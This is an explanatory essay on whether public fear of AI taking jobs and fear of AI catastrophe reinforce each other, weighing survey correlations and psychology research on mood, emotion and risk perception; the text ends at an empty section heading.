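# How fear of AI job loss and fear of AI catastrophe reinforce each other

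## What are the two fears, and what would count as one feeding the other?

People who worry about artificial intelligence tend to fear two different things, job loss and catastrophe. AI systems already write software and answer customers, and many people expect them to take over a large share of paid jobs, perhaps including their own. The feared catastrophe is that AI systems more capable than any person could kill everyone or take control of the world for good. By late 2026 news reports regularly carried both warnings. The idea that each fear makes the other worse is a claim about causes, and it is harder to check than it may seem.

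Rida Rahim, a second-year computer science student at New York Institute of Technology, mentioned both fears in an interview for Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, an article about AI companies that advertise the dangers of their own products. Rahim said that teachers and employers urge students to learn AI tools, while headlines suggest that AI "may eliminate jobs, destabilize industries, or create existential risks". Rahim thought this mixture left young people confused, anxious and sceptical. But Rahim was describing young people in general and did not say which fear comes first or whether either makes the other worse, and both could come from the headlines.

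Both fears have some basis. In May 2026, Fortune's *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (2026) reported that unemployment among American college graduates aged 22 to 27 was at its highest in a dozen years. How much of this AI caused is open to dispute. Burgess (2026), in *Young people should be optimistic about AI*, cites an estimate by The Economist that AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. Some of the loudest warnings of catastrophe come from inside the AI industry. A blog essay, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans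 within a decade at more than ten per cent.

### The terms

Job-loss fear is the worry that AI will remove work, whether one's own job or intended career (the personal form) or work in general (the societal form). Both forms appear in The Irish Times' *‘More harmful than helpful’* (2026), which consists of Financial Times interviews with young people. Misha, 24, who had just finished a master's degree in computing, expressed the personal form when he said AI had made his coding skills less valuable. Céleste Collet, a 21-year-old student who thought well of AI's potential, expressed the societal form, wondering how many jobs would be left in the future.

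The personal form of the fear concerns more than pay. Barry (2026) reports in *AI anxiety is so widespread* that accomplished professionals at his workshops ask whether the economy will still have a place for them. The personal and societal forms often occur together. *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that students in Hong Kong have told researchers that AI might take the positions they hoped for and also widen income gaps. But a person can have one fear without the other. The writer Rivka Galchen recounts that when a student asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton which careers AI would eliminate, he recommended becoming a plumber. A student who took that advice might lose the personal fear without becoming any less afraid for society.

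Catastrophe fear is the worry that AI could kill humanity or permanently take control from it. Existential dread is the same worry as a lasting feeling, but writers also use "existential" about careers. In Marketplace's *Why the job hunt feels particularly painful for Gen Z* (2026), the journalist Alissa Quart speaks of young applicants' "existential dread" about job interviews conducted by bots. *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)* (2025) proposes a clinical label for the "psychological and existential distress" of workers who lose their jobs to AI or expect to. Writers also use extinction metaphors for careers. Barak (2026) had to explain to a commenter that the title *AI is a meteor, don't be a dinosaur* referred to economic adaptation, not physical survival. A questionnaire about "existential" worry over AI may therefore also pick up job-loss fear, and the link it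 finds between the two fears would be partly due to the shared wording.

Three more terms come from the debate about AI's future. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. A timeline is a person's forecast of when AGI or comparable AI will arrive, and a short timeline puts that within a few years. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. In The Spectator's example, a p(doom) of 0.1 means a ten per cent chance.

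A p(doom) often comes without a date, and without one, a person can't tell whether the danger falls within their own plans. Landymore reports in *AGI In the Sky* that a student left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she was concerned that AGI might kill her before she graduated. In *An appeal to people who are smarter than me*, an online forum post, an English literature graduate describes spending every free second looking up p(doom) estimates and predicted dates, and finding forecasts of death within three years, within ten, in the late 2030s, or not at all.

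### Four ways the fears could be connected

One fear reinforces the other when a rise in the first causes a rise in the second. People can have both fears without this happening. Job-loss fear could increase catastrophe fear, as when a translator who loses clients to AI begins to find talk of an AI takeover easier to believe. Catastrophe fear could also increase job-loss fear, because someone newly convinced that superhuman AI is close will probably expect it to be able to do jobs such as accountancy.

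A common cause, such as general anxiety or belief in fast AI progress, could also raise both fears. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, listed four fears to students in a graduation speech that Fortune (2026) covered: the machines are coming, jobs are evaporating, the climate is breaking and politics is fractured. A student who is generally gloomy could hold all four without the fear of machines and the fear of job loss feeding each other.

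The fears might also compete for attention. The distraction claim is that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from present harms such as job loss. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, one of the sceptics SmarterArticles mentions, calls Terminator scenarios a large distraction from real issues. The table shows the result each relation predicts.

| Relation | Survey at one moment | Experiment with random assignment | Before-and-after comparison |
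|---|---|---|---|
| Job-loss fear raises catastrophe fear | People with more of one fear have more of the other | Making people worry about work raises their catastrophe fear | Catastrophe fear climbs after layoffs, most among the workers at risk |
| Catastrophe fear raises job-loss fear | The same pattern | Making people worry about extinction raises their job-loss fear | Job-loss fear climbs after extinction warnings, without fresh news about jobs |
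| A common cause raises both | The same pattern, but it fades among people with equal anxiety and equal belief in fast progress | Moving one fear leaves the other alone; moving the common cause moves both | Both fears climb after an event such as a striking new AI model |
| The fears compete | Among people equally concerned about AI overall, more of one fear goes with less of the other | Raising one fear lowers the other | One fear dips while the other fills the news |

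If the fears are independent, every cell should come up empty: no correlation, and no movement in one when the other changes.

Experiments are the strongest of the three methods because a coin toss decides who reads the worrying article, so anxious people are equally likely to land in either group. The weakness of experiments here is that someone who reads about AI replacing lawyers also learns that AI can do legal work. If that reader's fear of catastrophe then rises, the cause may be the news about AI's abilities rather than worry about jobs. A careful experimenter would add a third group that reads about the same abilities but not the layoffs.

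The week of Coxon's resignation shows how hard it is to get a clean before-and-after comparison. SmarterArticles treats the resignation as having moved public opinion. In October 2025, 53 per cent of Americans in a YouGov survey thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity; in mid-September 2026, 63 per cent in a Public First poll saw at least a moderate risk of it. But "moderate risk" is easier to agree to than "likely", so the wording may explain much of the ten-point difference. Coxon's statement was also about the speed of AI progress as well as death, and described companies racing towards AI that improves itself. Even if job-loss fear had jumped that week, the cause might have been a new belief in fast progress rather than fear of catastrophe. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask the same people the same questions before and after, covering both fears and how fast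 they think AI is moving.

Readers can also mistake a ranking for evidence that the two fears compete. TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* says in its headline that people are "really worried" about their jobs instead, which ranks one fear above the other. One item in a ranking can rise only if another falls, so a person whose two fears have both doubled will still put one of them second. To detect competition, a researcher has to measure each fear on its own scale.

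Several of the relations can hold at once. General anxiety might raise both fears while the news pulls attention from one to the other, so a survey would show them rising together and miss the competition. For the fears to reinforce *each other*, both of the first two relations have to hold, and even then the effect may be modest. Suppose that a one-point rise in either fear raises the other by 0.3 points. A layoff that adds one point to job-loss fear then adds 0.3 to catastrophe fear, which adds another 0.09 to job-loss fear, and so on in shrinking steps. The total rise in job-loss fear is 1/(1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.1 points, so the loop makes the original increase only about a tenth larger. For a runaway spiral, a rise in either fear would have to raise the other by nearly as much.

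### Why a correlation cannot settle it

Much of what is offered as evidence does not show even a correlation between the two fears. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core*, a newsletter on young Americans, prints one reader's fear of never having time for a meaningful career and a 19-year-old's remark that AI is "the best weapon against humanity". These are two different people with one worry each, and the second was complaining mostly about data and water. The newsletter treats such worries as parts of one puzzle. That may fairly describe a generation, but both fears can exist in a generation even if no single person has both.

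A survey finding that the same people have both fears would not by itself show whether one feeds the other. Suppose general anxiety correlates at 0.6 with each fear, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relation, and is the only link between them. The two fears will still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, even though neither affects the other. A direct effect of job-loss fear on catastrophe fear could produce the same correlation without anxiety, and so could an effect in the opposite direction.

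The usual remedy is to measure anxiety and compare people with equal scores. In this example, that should reduce the correlation to zero, but only if the questionnaire measures anxiety perfectly. If 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflects real anxiety and the rest is noise, a correlation of about 0.14 remains, which a researcher could mistake for evidence that the fears reinforce each other.

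A study by Lee (2026), in *Student Wellbeing and Labor Market Disruption*, shows the difficulty in practice. Lee surveyed 70 college students once about AI and their job prospects, their symptoms of depression and anxiety, and their intolerance of uncertainty, meaning how badly they cope with not knowing what will happen. Lee treats this intolerance as a moderator, something that changes how strongly worry about AI is associated with the symptoms, but it could just as well be a common cause. Someone who copes badly with uncertainty has reason to dread both an unsettled career and an unsettled future for humanity. The survey also can't show whether worry about AI leads to low mood or the reverse. With only 70 people, an observed correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.55.

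Belief in fast AI progress could cause both fears, or it could be how one fear leads to the other. *How my students think about AI* describes students who see AI as having improved in much the same way as other technologies. If belief in fast progress drives both fears, students like these should score low on both, and researchers should adjust for that belief. But a student's worry about work might lead her to read about AI, become convinced that progress is fast, and only then begin to fear catastrophe. In her case, adjusting for the belief would remove a real effect of one fear on the other. Following the same people over several years would help show which change came first, but it would not rule out a common cause that acts on one fear sooner than on the other.

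### Feeling and belief

Fear includes both belief and feeling, and one can change without the other. A person's p(doom), their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, measures belief, while anxiety scores and lost sleep measure feeling. Fear of job loss reinforces fear of catastrophe if it makes a person think catastrophe is more likely or makes the thought of it more distressing. For example, an illustrator who loses commissions to image generators might still think catastrophe is five per cent likely but lie awake over it for the first time.

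Many people seem to believe in the danger without feeling much about it. The blog SmarterArticles compares the polls with a march in London in February 2026, which drew about three hundred people and which its organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. The blog infers that most people believe in the danger but are not moved by it. That is a little hasty, since a frightened person may see no use in marching. Still, Galchen admits to thinking about existential threats less intensely than about pets, and surely other people do too.

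Reports of strong feeling usually reveal little about belief. Shammas (2026), in *Parents confront a new fear*, describes Molly Kinder reading the extinction warnings on the way home from her children's school and stopping abruptly in the street. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, cites a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses fears about AI with clients inside and outside the technology industry. Her account is decent evidence of distress among people who seek therapy, but it doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is or how many of them are mainly worried about work.

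Belief and feeling can each influence the other. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses "existential mood" for a public feeling that arises from people's assumptions about how probable extinction is and whether it could come soon. Psychologists also study the reverse, affect generalisation, in which a bad mood caused by one danger influences people's estimates of unrelated dangers.

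The difference affects how to judge any reinforcement. If someone learns what AI can do by losing work to it, their higher p(doom) may be a sensible inference or a mistaken one, and others can argue with it. If their p(doom) rises only because a bad month of job applications has lowered their mood, the distress is real but isn't evidence about AI.

Researchers therefore need to ask about probability and distress separately, and to name each danger. The long-running surveys mostly do neither. Gallup has tracked how young Americans feel about AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that excitement fell by 18 points and hopefulness by 11 even among those who use it daily, but these figures measure mood. The Pew Research Center asks Americans whether they are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who said yes rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent by mid-2026, but people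 can give that answer because they lost a job, because they see a 50 per cent chance of AI catastrophe, or because they dislike chatbots.

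## Do people who fear for jobs also fear catastrophe?

People who worry more about job loss from AI usually also worry more about something close to an AI takeover, according to a few research teams that asked the same people about both. The link is moderate, and much of it may come from a general unease about AI or from the way people fill in questionnaires.

The longest list of worries comes from Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making. Its *Study Report*, by Travis M., covers an October 2025 survey in which 403 American adults rated sixteen concerns about AI, shown one at a time in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). The job-loss item was about AI replacing human labour on a large scale across society. Two other items, superintelligence and ceding control, were close to fear of catastrophe. The survey defined superintelligence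 as AI that drastically surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilisation, potentially to humanity's harm. Ceding control meant that AI makes more and more decisions and people have less say over the future. Job loss had the fourth-highest average rating, ceding control the seventh and superintelligence the thirteenth, but all three averaged above "somewhat concerned".

People who rated any one of the sixteen concerns higher tended to rate each of the others higher too. The average correlation across the 120 pairs was 0.48, which means that answers on two concerns had about 23 per cent of their variation in common (the correlation squared). If the answers followed a bell curve, about 66 of every 100 people in the more worried half on one concern would also be in the more worried half on another, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

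An average over 120 pairs doesn't show how strongly worries about jobs and superintelligence correlate, since any one pair can lie well above or below it. There is some link, because every pair was statistically significant at p < 0.002, which in a sample of 403 requires a correlation of at least about 0.15. The size of the correlation bears on whether the two fears compete. Suppose that any two worries correlate at 0.48 only because some people are more concerned about AI in general than others. If jobs and superintelligence correlated at 0.60, they would have a link beyond this general concern. If they correlated at 0.35, then among people with the same general concern, those who worried more about one would tend to worry less about the other (a partial correlation of about −0.25), as we would expect if the fears compete.

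Travis M. also offers a factor analysis as evidence that people have an overall level of concern about AI. This method looks for a few hidden variables behind many answers, and one factor accounted for about half of the variation. That result adds little to the average correlation, because when sixteen answers correlate at 0.48 on average, the largest factor has to account for roughly (1 + 15 × 0.48)/16, or 51 per cent, of the variation.

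It is also unclear how much the participants were thinking about catastrophe. Half of them read only one-sentence definitions. The other half also read longer descriptions, including a warning that superintelligence could end all life on earth. Average concern in this second group was 0.14 points higher, a difference that chance could explain. Travis M. asked about general concern before and after the sixteen items, which could have shown whether reading about many dangers makes people more worried overall, but did not report the change.

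### General concern and answering habits

Some people choose high numbers on a questionnaire whatever the question, which makes unrelated worries look related. If this habit accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in every answer, an observed correlation of 0.48 would correspond to a correlation of only 0.35 between the worries themselves. Random error has the opposite effect. Someone who ticks 3 today might tick 2 tomorrow, which weakens the correlation between single questions. If only 70 per cent of the variation in each answer were stable, 0.48 would correspond to a true correlation of nearly 0.7. Travis M. estimates neither effect, so the published figure could be too high or too low.

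A larger American survey suggests that answering habits, general worry or both play a big part. In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) analysed 5,255 adults' answers to an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey. Six of the questions asked how concerned people were about particular AI risks, including job loss, bias and the misuse of personal information. A statistical model sorted the respondents into four groups by their pattern of answers. The usual answer to all six questions was "extremely concerned" in one group (29 per cent of respondents), "very concerned" in another (43 per cent) and "somewhat concerned" in a third (18 per cent). So roughly nine in ten respondents belonged to a group whose typical answer hardly depended on the risk.

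Job loss stood out a little. Members of the most alarmed group had a 94 per cent chance of choosing "extremely concerned" about impersonation by AI, but a 74 per cent chance for jobs. Still, answers to questions with the same response scale were more strongly correlated than the four groups could explain. Rafe and colleagues regard this as a known feature of such models, not a fault in the grouping, but a habit of ticking the same box would also produce it.

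The same people also rated six local driving hazards, including speeding, drunk driving and danger to cyclists, and the group most alarmed about AI rated all six as more serious than any other group did. The differences were small. On a scale where 1 means a major problem and 3 means no problem, the most alarmed group gave danger to cyclists and pedestrians an average of 1.54, against 1.79 in the group least concerned about AI. Fear of AI is unlikely to explain concern about drunk driving. Rafe and colleagues attribute the pattern to worldviews that make people see many kinds of risk as serious. Such a worldview, an anxious temperament or a tendency to choose extreme answers could produce high scores on both job-loss fear and catastrophe fear. The Pew survey had no question about extinction, so Rafe and colleagues could not test this directly.

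Research on this kind of link predates ChatGPT. McClure (2018), in *"You're fired," says the robot*, used the Chapman Survey of American Fears, a national survey of 1,541 people's worries about crime, disasters, technology, unemployment and other topics. McClure classed those who feared robots, AI and technology they did not understand as "technophobes". More than a third of the sample fitted the definition, according to Baylor University's announcement of the study, *People Afraid of Robots* (2017). Technophobes were more likely than other people to fear unemployment and financial insecurity, and to report anxiety-related mental health problems.

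McClure told the university that technophobes are "not simply a subgroup of generally fearful people". The result on mental health makes this hard to accept without more evidence, because general anxiety is an obvious possible common cause. McClure also asks whether fear of technology "exacerbates" fear of unemployment, but a single survey cannot show that it does. Fear of robots is also not the same as fear of catastrophe, since a warehouse worker may fear robots because they could take over warehouse jobs.

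### One fear or two?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found two separate fears of AI, so it makes sense to ask whether one strengthens the other. In a factor analysis of data from their survey experiments, existential risks and immediate risks fell under separate factors, and they count job loss among the immediate risks. This seems to contradict the single dominant factor in the Clearer Thinking survey, but both results can be true of the same answers.

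Two fears can form separate factors in a survey without being independent. Suppose a survey asks three questions about job loss and three about an AI takeover. Answers to questions on the same subject correlate at 0.6, and answers to questions on different subjects correlate at 0.4. A researcher who looks for one dominant factor will find one that accounts for 57 per cent of the variation. If the researcher allows two factors, a job factor and a takeover factor will appear, because answers are more closely correlated within each subject than across subjects. But those two factors will themselves correlate at 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Height and weight are similarly distinct but related, since taller people are usually heavier. To learn how closely the two fears go together, one needs the correlation between the factors, which Hoes and Gilardi do not give in the main text of their article.

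Other questionnaires have the same structure. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of university music students, used a 21-item scale on which anxiety about job replacement and anxiety about AI's wider risks to society formed separate factors. Yet the whole scale had a Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that rises towards 1 as items correlate more strongly, of 0.952, which implies an average correlation of about 0.49 between items.

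Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, asked 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about eight possible outcomes of AI, including AI threatening a job the respondent has trained for and enjoys, and robots becoming conscious. The eight answers formed a single scale with an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation between answers of about 0.46. This is close to Clearer Thinking's 0.48, even though the surveys asked about rather different things. The similarity suggests that any two AI worries will correlate about this strongly when Americans are asked about both in the same survey, and that the link between fears about jobs and catastrophe may not be special.

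*The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) comes closest to answering this question. Uğur and Dursun, of Sakarya University in Türkiye, surveyed 1,151 adults between July and October 2024. Six statements measured anxiety about job replacement, for example that AI will lead to widespread job losses. Three measured fear of what they call a "cybernetic revolt", for example that AI may one day act against human control. The two sets of statements formed separate factors, and people's scores on them correlated at 0.417, so they shared about 17 per cent of their variation. Correcting for random error, using the reliabilities they report, raises the correlation to about 0.47.

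This is decent evidence that fear for jobs and fear of losing control to AI go together, but some other correlations in the survey are odd. General anxiety about AI correlated at 0.61 with eagerness to learn about it, and suspicion that AI serves surveillance and control correlated at 0.46 with confidence in using technology. If anything, one would expect anxious people to be less eager and suspicious people to be less confident. A tendency among respondents to agree with any statement would explain both results, and it would also inflate the link between job fear and revolt fear. A more charitable explanation is that people who follow AI closely are both more curious and more worried. Uğur and Dursun found that the link between anxiety and eagerness turned negative once they adjusted for other attitudes, but they did not test whether the link between job fear and revolt fear holds after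 a similar adjustment. The published article has a placeholder where the full table of correlations should be. Uğur and Dursun also recruited through mailing lists, social media, schools and public institutions, so the sample was not random.

There is weak evidence that somewhat different people have each fear. In the Sakarya survey, women scored slightly higher on fear of revolt and men slightly higher on fear of job replacement, but neither difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who called themselves spiritual were more concerned about superintelligence (a correlation of 0.20), while concern about jobs had no correlation as strong as 0.15 with any personal characteristic that Travis M. examined. These effects are small, so many people could still have both fears.

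### Society's jobs and one's own

People are much more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs in general than to worry about losing their own. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56 per cent in April 2025. Only 30 per cent of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, though this had risen from 21 per cent.

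The gap was widest among the young. Of the generation born between 1997 and 2008, 81 per cent expected fewer jobs, more than in any older generation, but only 26 per cent of those in work were concerned about their own. The second figure may understate their personal fear, because Quinnipiac University asked only people with jobs about obsolescence, which left out students and graduates who could not find work. It also asked only about a person's current job. A student who works in a café and hopes to become a programmer could be worried about her future career but not her current job. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to be concerned about their jobs (32 per cent against 22 per cent).

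The Clearer Thinking survey had a similar result for AI's effects as a whole. Forty-three per cent of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and only 2.4 per cent were more concerned about themselves.

The job questions in the Clearer Thinking and Sakarya surveys are mostly about society rather than the respondent's own work. It isn't very surprising if someone who expects AI to upend the labour market also expects it to escape human control, since both are pessimistic forecasts about the world. There is little evidence on whether people who fear for their own jobs are more afraid of catastrophe.

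*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) links fear of job loss to existential anxiety, but it doesn't measure the belief that AI could wipe out humanity. The study surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia in the second half of 2023. Those who strongly agreed that they feared AI might soon replace them at their job scored an average of 9.35 out of 13 on a scale of existential anxiety, compared with 5.85 for those who strongly disagreed. The scale covers worry about death, guilt, fate and whether life has meaning. It was adapted from an existing questionnaire by adding a phrase about recent AI development before each statement. A high score may therefore reflect worry about a career rather than about extinction.

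The data are also weak. The article's text lists 55 people who strongly disagreed, but its table lists 26. The respondents were volunteers who found the survey on social media. At most, the study shows that people who fear for their own jobs also report more distress about life in general.

### Age, and the missing survey

Much of the public discussion concerns young people, so it would help to know whether the two fears are more closely linked among them. Trends by age offer suggestive evidence. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 Americans from June 2026. The table compares its results with those from 2024.

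| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2024 | More concerned than excited about AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Pew asked about job losses and general concern over AI, but neither question measures fear of catastrophe. Among adults under 30, the expectation of job losses rose by 12 points in two years and general concern rose by 16. Among people aged 50 to 64, the expectation of job losses rose by 3 points while general concern fell by 9. A group can evidently expect more job losses without becoming more worried about AI overall, so the two increases among younger adults don't show that fear for jobs is driving a wider fear of AI. Older people close to retirement may expect the losses to fall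 mostly on others.

The surveys that come closer to measuring the overlap between the two fears show little difference by age. Uğur and Dursun found only trivial differences between age groups on all nine of their scales, including job replacement and revolt. In the Clearer Thinking survey, age did not predict overall concern. Neither result shows whether the same young people have both worries.

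No known poll shows whether the people who worry about jobs also worry about extinction, either across the public as a whole or by age. Separate polls give only a wide range for the overlap. In June 2026, 71 per cent of Americans told Pew that AI will mean fewer jobs, and that September 63 per cent told Public First that they saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If the same people had answered both polls, between 34 and 63 per cent could have held both beliefs. If the beliefs were unrelated, about 45 per cent would have held both. The figures are therefore consistent with a strong positive link, no link, or a tendency for people with one belief to reject the other.

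The data for a small version of the missing table already exist, because each of Clearer Thinking's 403 participants rated both job loss and superintelligence and gave their age. But four equal age groups would have only about a hundred people each, and in a group that size an observed correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.31 to 0.62. Only a large difference between young and old would show up. A pollster with several thousand respondents could detect much smaller differences by adding one question about extinction to a survey that already asks about jobs.

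## How could worry about one danger raise worry about another?

People who worry more about AI taking jobs also tend to worry more about AI escaping human control, but the surveys do not show why. Psychologists have proposed several ways worry about one danger could raise worry about another, and a rival theory predicts the opposite. They tested these ideas mainly on causes of death, terrorism, climate change and the COVID-19 pandemic, so applying them to AI is inference except where a study asked about AI itself.

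### A bad mood that spreads

The classic evidence for affect generalisation is a 1983 experiment by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, described in Lerner and Keltner's *Beyond valence* (2000). Participants read newspaper stories meant to put them in a good or a bad mood, then estimated how many people die each year from causes such as heart attacks. Those who read the upsetting stories gave higher estimates, even for causes of death unrelated to the stories.

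One common explanation is that a bad mood brings bad memories to mind, and people draw on those memories when they judge a risk. The other is that people use their current feelings as a shortcut when a question is hard. Asked how satisfied they are with life as a whole, for example, they tend to notice how they feel rather than go through work, health and family. But if they realise that their mood comes from something irrelevant, such as the weather, it has little or no effect on their answer.

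That limit could make fear of job loss unusually likely to raise other fears of AI. Suppose a graduate is miserable after a run of rejections. If she knows the rejections caused her mood, she may set it aside when she estimates deaths from floods. But if she blames AI for the rejections, her mood will seem relevant to a question about AI, and she has less reason to set it aside. The effect could also run the other way. Someone who feels gloomy after reading about extinction might then look at job adverts and think less of their chances.

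Mood may also affect people's estimates of extinction risk more than their estimates of flood risk, because they can remember past floods, whereas human extinction has never happened. But they might just repeat an expert's estimate, in which case mood would matter less.

If mood alone connects the two fears, people who fear for their jobs should also overestimate dangers unrelated to AI. The Pew respondents most alarmed about AI also took drunk driving more seriously, but Pew did not change anyone's mood, so its survey can't show that mood was the cause.

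### Fear, anger and control

Johnson and Tversky compared good moods with bad ones, but people who lose work to AI may be frightened, angry or both. Lerner and Keltner argued that fear should raise estimates of risk and anger should lower them, because dangers seem worse when they are poorly understood and hard to control. Fear involves uncertainty and a sense that circumstances determine events, while anger involves certainty about what happened and a sense that people can control events.

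Lerner and Keltner gave 97 students at the University of California questionnaires on how prone they were to fear and anger. The students then estimated the yearly number of American deaths from twelve causes, including strokes, brain cancer and floods, knowing that car accidents killed 50,000. The more fearful students gave higher estimates and the angrier students gave lower ones. The test statistics imply correlations of about 0.24 for fear and −0.20 for anger, each with the other emotion held constant. These effects are small, and because the study measured temperament, it could not show that fear caused the higher estimates.

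Later experiments came closer to showing cause. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner found the same opposing effects when they induced fear or anger in participants, and people's sense of control helped explain the difference. Angry people's risk estimates were closer to happy people's than to fearful people's. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* extended the result to a national sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. Fear increased their risk estimates and plans to take precautions, while anger reduced both.

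A recent replication gives some reason for doubt. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three of the four 2001 studies with 780 Americans. The predicted pattern held for people's overall optimism about future events in their lives, for positive events and for events whose likelihood was ambiguous, but not for negative events. An AI catastrophe is negative and its likelihood is ambiguous, so it is unclear which result applies. Lu and colleagues also left out the experiment that induced emotions, so the best evidence for cause has not had a replication of this kind.

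If the theory is right, job loss could raise or lower fear of catastrophe. A copywriter who feels powerless to stop AI from eliminating her trade should become more pessimistic about other things AI might do. A colleague who is furious with the manager who replaced him with AI should become less pessimistic. Conversely, someone who fears that humanity will lose control of AI may also come to feel they can't control their career. Nearly all the AI surveys described so far asked people how "concerned" they were or whether they agreed with a gloomy statement, and frightened and angry people might answer these questions the same way.

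The theory also suggests that the effect might stop once the original problem has been dealt with. Lerner and Keltner cite an experiment in which anger about a crime made people more punitive towards unrelated wrongdoers, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment. If fear works in the same way, a graduate's p(doom) should fall after a job offer, even if nothing about AI has changed. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking final-year students the same questions before and after they find work.

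### Vivid cases

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a rule of thumb psychologists call the availability heuristic. It is often sensible, since common things tend to be easier to remember, but a single memorable case can make a rare danger seem common.

The best-known illustration is a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, which Pachur re-examined in *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024). Lichtenstein's team asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from each of 41 causes, and concluded that people overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and murder, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and asthma. Newspaper coverage had a similar slant. Murder killed 23 per cent fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper the team examined reported it 9.6 times as often.

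Pachur found that only half of this conclusion held up. He combined the original American estimates, from 74 people, with data from 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. In all three countries the media gave dramatic deaths too much coverage. But people's estimates were reliably skewed in the same way only in the American data, and the combined data favoured there being no such skew. Pachur's further analyses suggest that people rely more on what has happened to those they know than on the news. He compared rankings of causes rather than numbers of deaths, so he could have missed subtler errors.

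If that is right, a friend's redundancy should raise fear of job loss more than a month of headlines about layoffs. But it is harder to see how availability would connect job loss to catastrophe. Remembering three friends who lost work to AI makes it easier to imagine a fourth, but none of those memories is an example of AI killing anyone. They could make a takeover seem likelier only if they counted as examples of something broader, such as AI outdoing people. The same problem arises in reverse, because a film about a robot uprising contains few examples of people losing their jobs to AI.

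Availability therefore seems more plausible as a common cause of the two fears. A person whose friends talk constantly about AI will hear about both layoffs and extinction, and will easily recall both. Researchers could test this by asking people how many layoffs and how many extinction warnings they can recall, then checking whether those who recall more layoffs also fear extinction more.

### Uncertainty and rumination

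A law student who is intolerant of uncertainty might start by wondering whether there will still be legal jobs when she graduates. That depends on how fast AI improves, which may lead her to ask whether anyone will be able to control it. None of these questions has a settled answer, so each can keep her worrying about the others. She could also start by worrying about extinction and end up doubting her choice of degree.

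In Lee's survey of college students, those more anxious about AI and careers had more symptoms of depression and anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant after Lee adjusted for intolerance of uncertainty. This would make sense if worry about AI and careers partly reflects a broader difficulty with uncertainty. The evidence is weak, though, because in a sample of 70 even a correlation of 0.2 would not be statistically significant.

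Lee also found that among students who coped well with uncertainty, the more anxious ones did more to improve their prospects, for example by changing subject or taking an extra qualification. This link was weaker among those who coped badly. Lee suggests that they may get stuck when they have to decide. If so, their question about work stays unresolved for longer and has more time to bring other questions to mind, although Lee did not test that step.

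Rumination, or repeatedly going over the same distressing thoughts, could keep such questions alive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Worry and Rumination* combined 719 results from 69,305 people. It found that worry correlated at a little over 0.5 with both rumination in general and brooding, a gloomier form of it, or about 0.6 after correction for measurement error. Worry correlated at only 0.28 with a more reflective kind of rumination. People who worry a lot therefore also tend to brood, although worry and brooding are distinct. These correlations are between general habits of thinking, so they do not show that one particular worry sets off another.

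The English literature graduate who kept looking up p(doom) estimates may be an example, because the forecasts disagreed and never settled the question. But one forum post can't show whether such a person would also have become more worried about work.

To test whether intolerance of uncertainty connects fear of AI job loss with fear of AI catastrophe, researchers would need to measure all three in the same people, preferably more than once. Lee's questions about AI covered only careers. The Sakarya and Clearer Thinking surveys covered both fears, but participants answered only once.

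Clinical writing on AI anxiety has much the same gap. The diagnosis proposed for workers replaced by AI includes "existential distress," which could mean a lost sense of purpose rather than fear of extinction. To find out whether one fear worsens the other, a therapist could ask about each separately at every session and see whether treating the worry about work also eases the worry about catastrophe. If both eased, though, therapy might only have lowered the client's general anxiety.

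### The finite pool of worry

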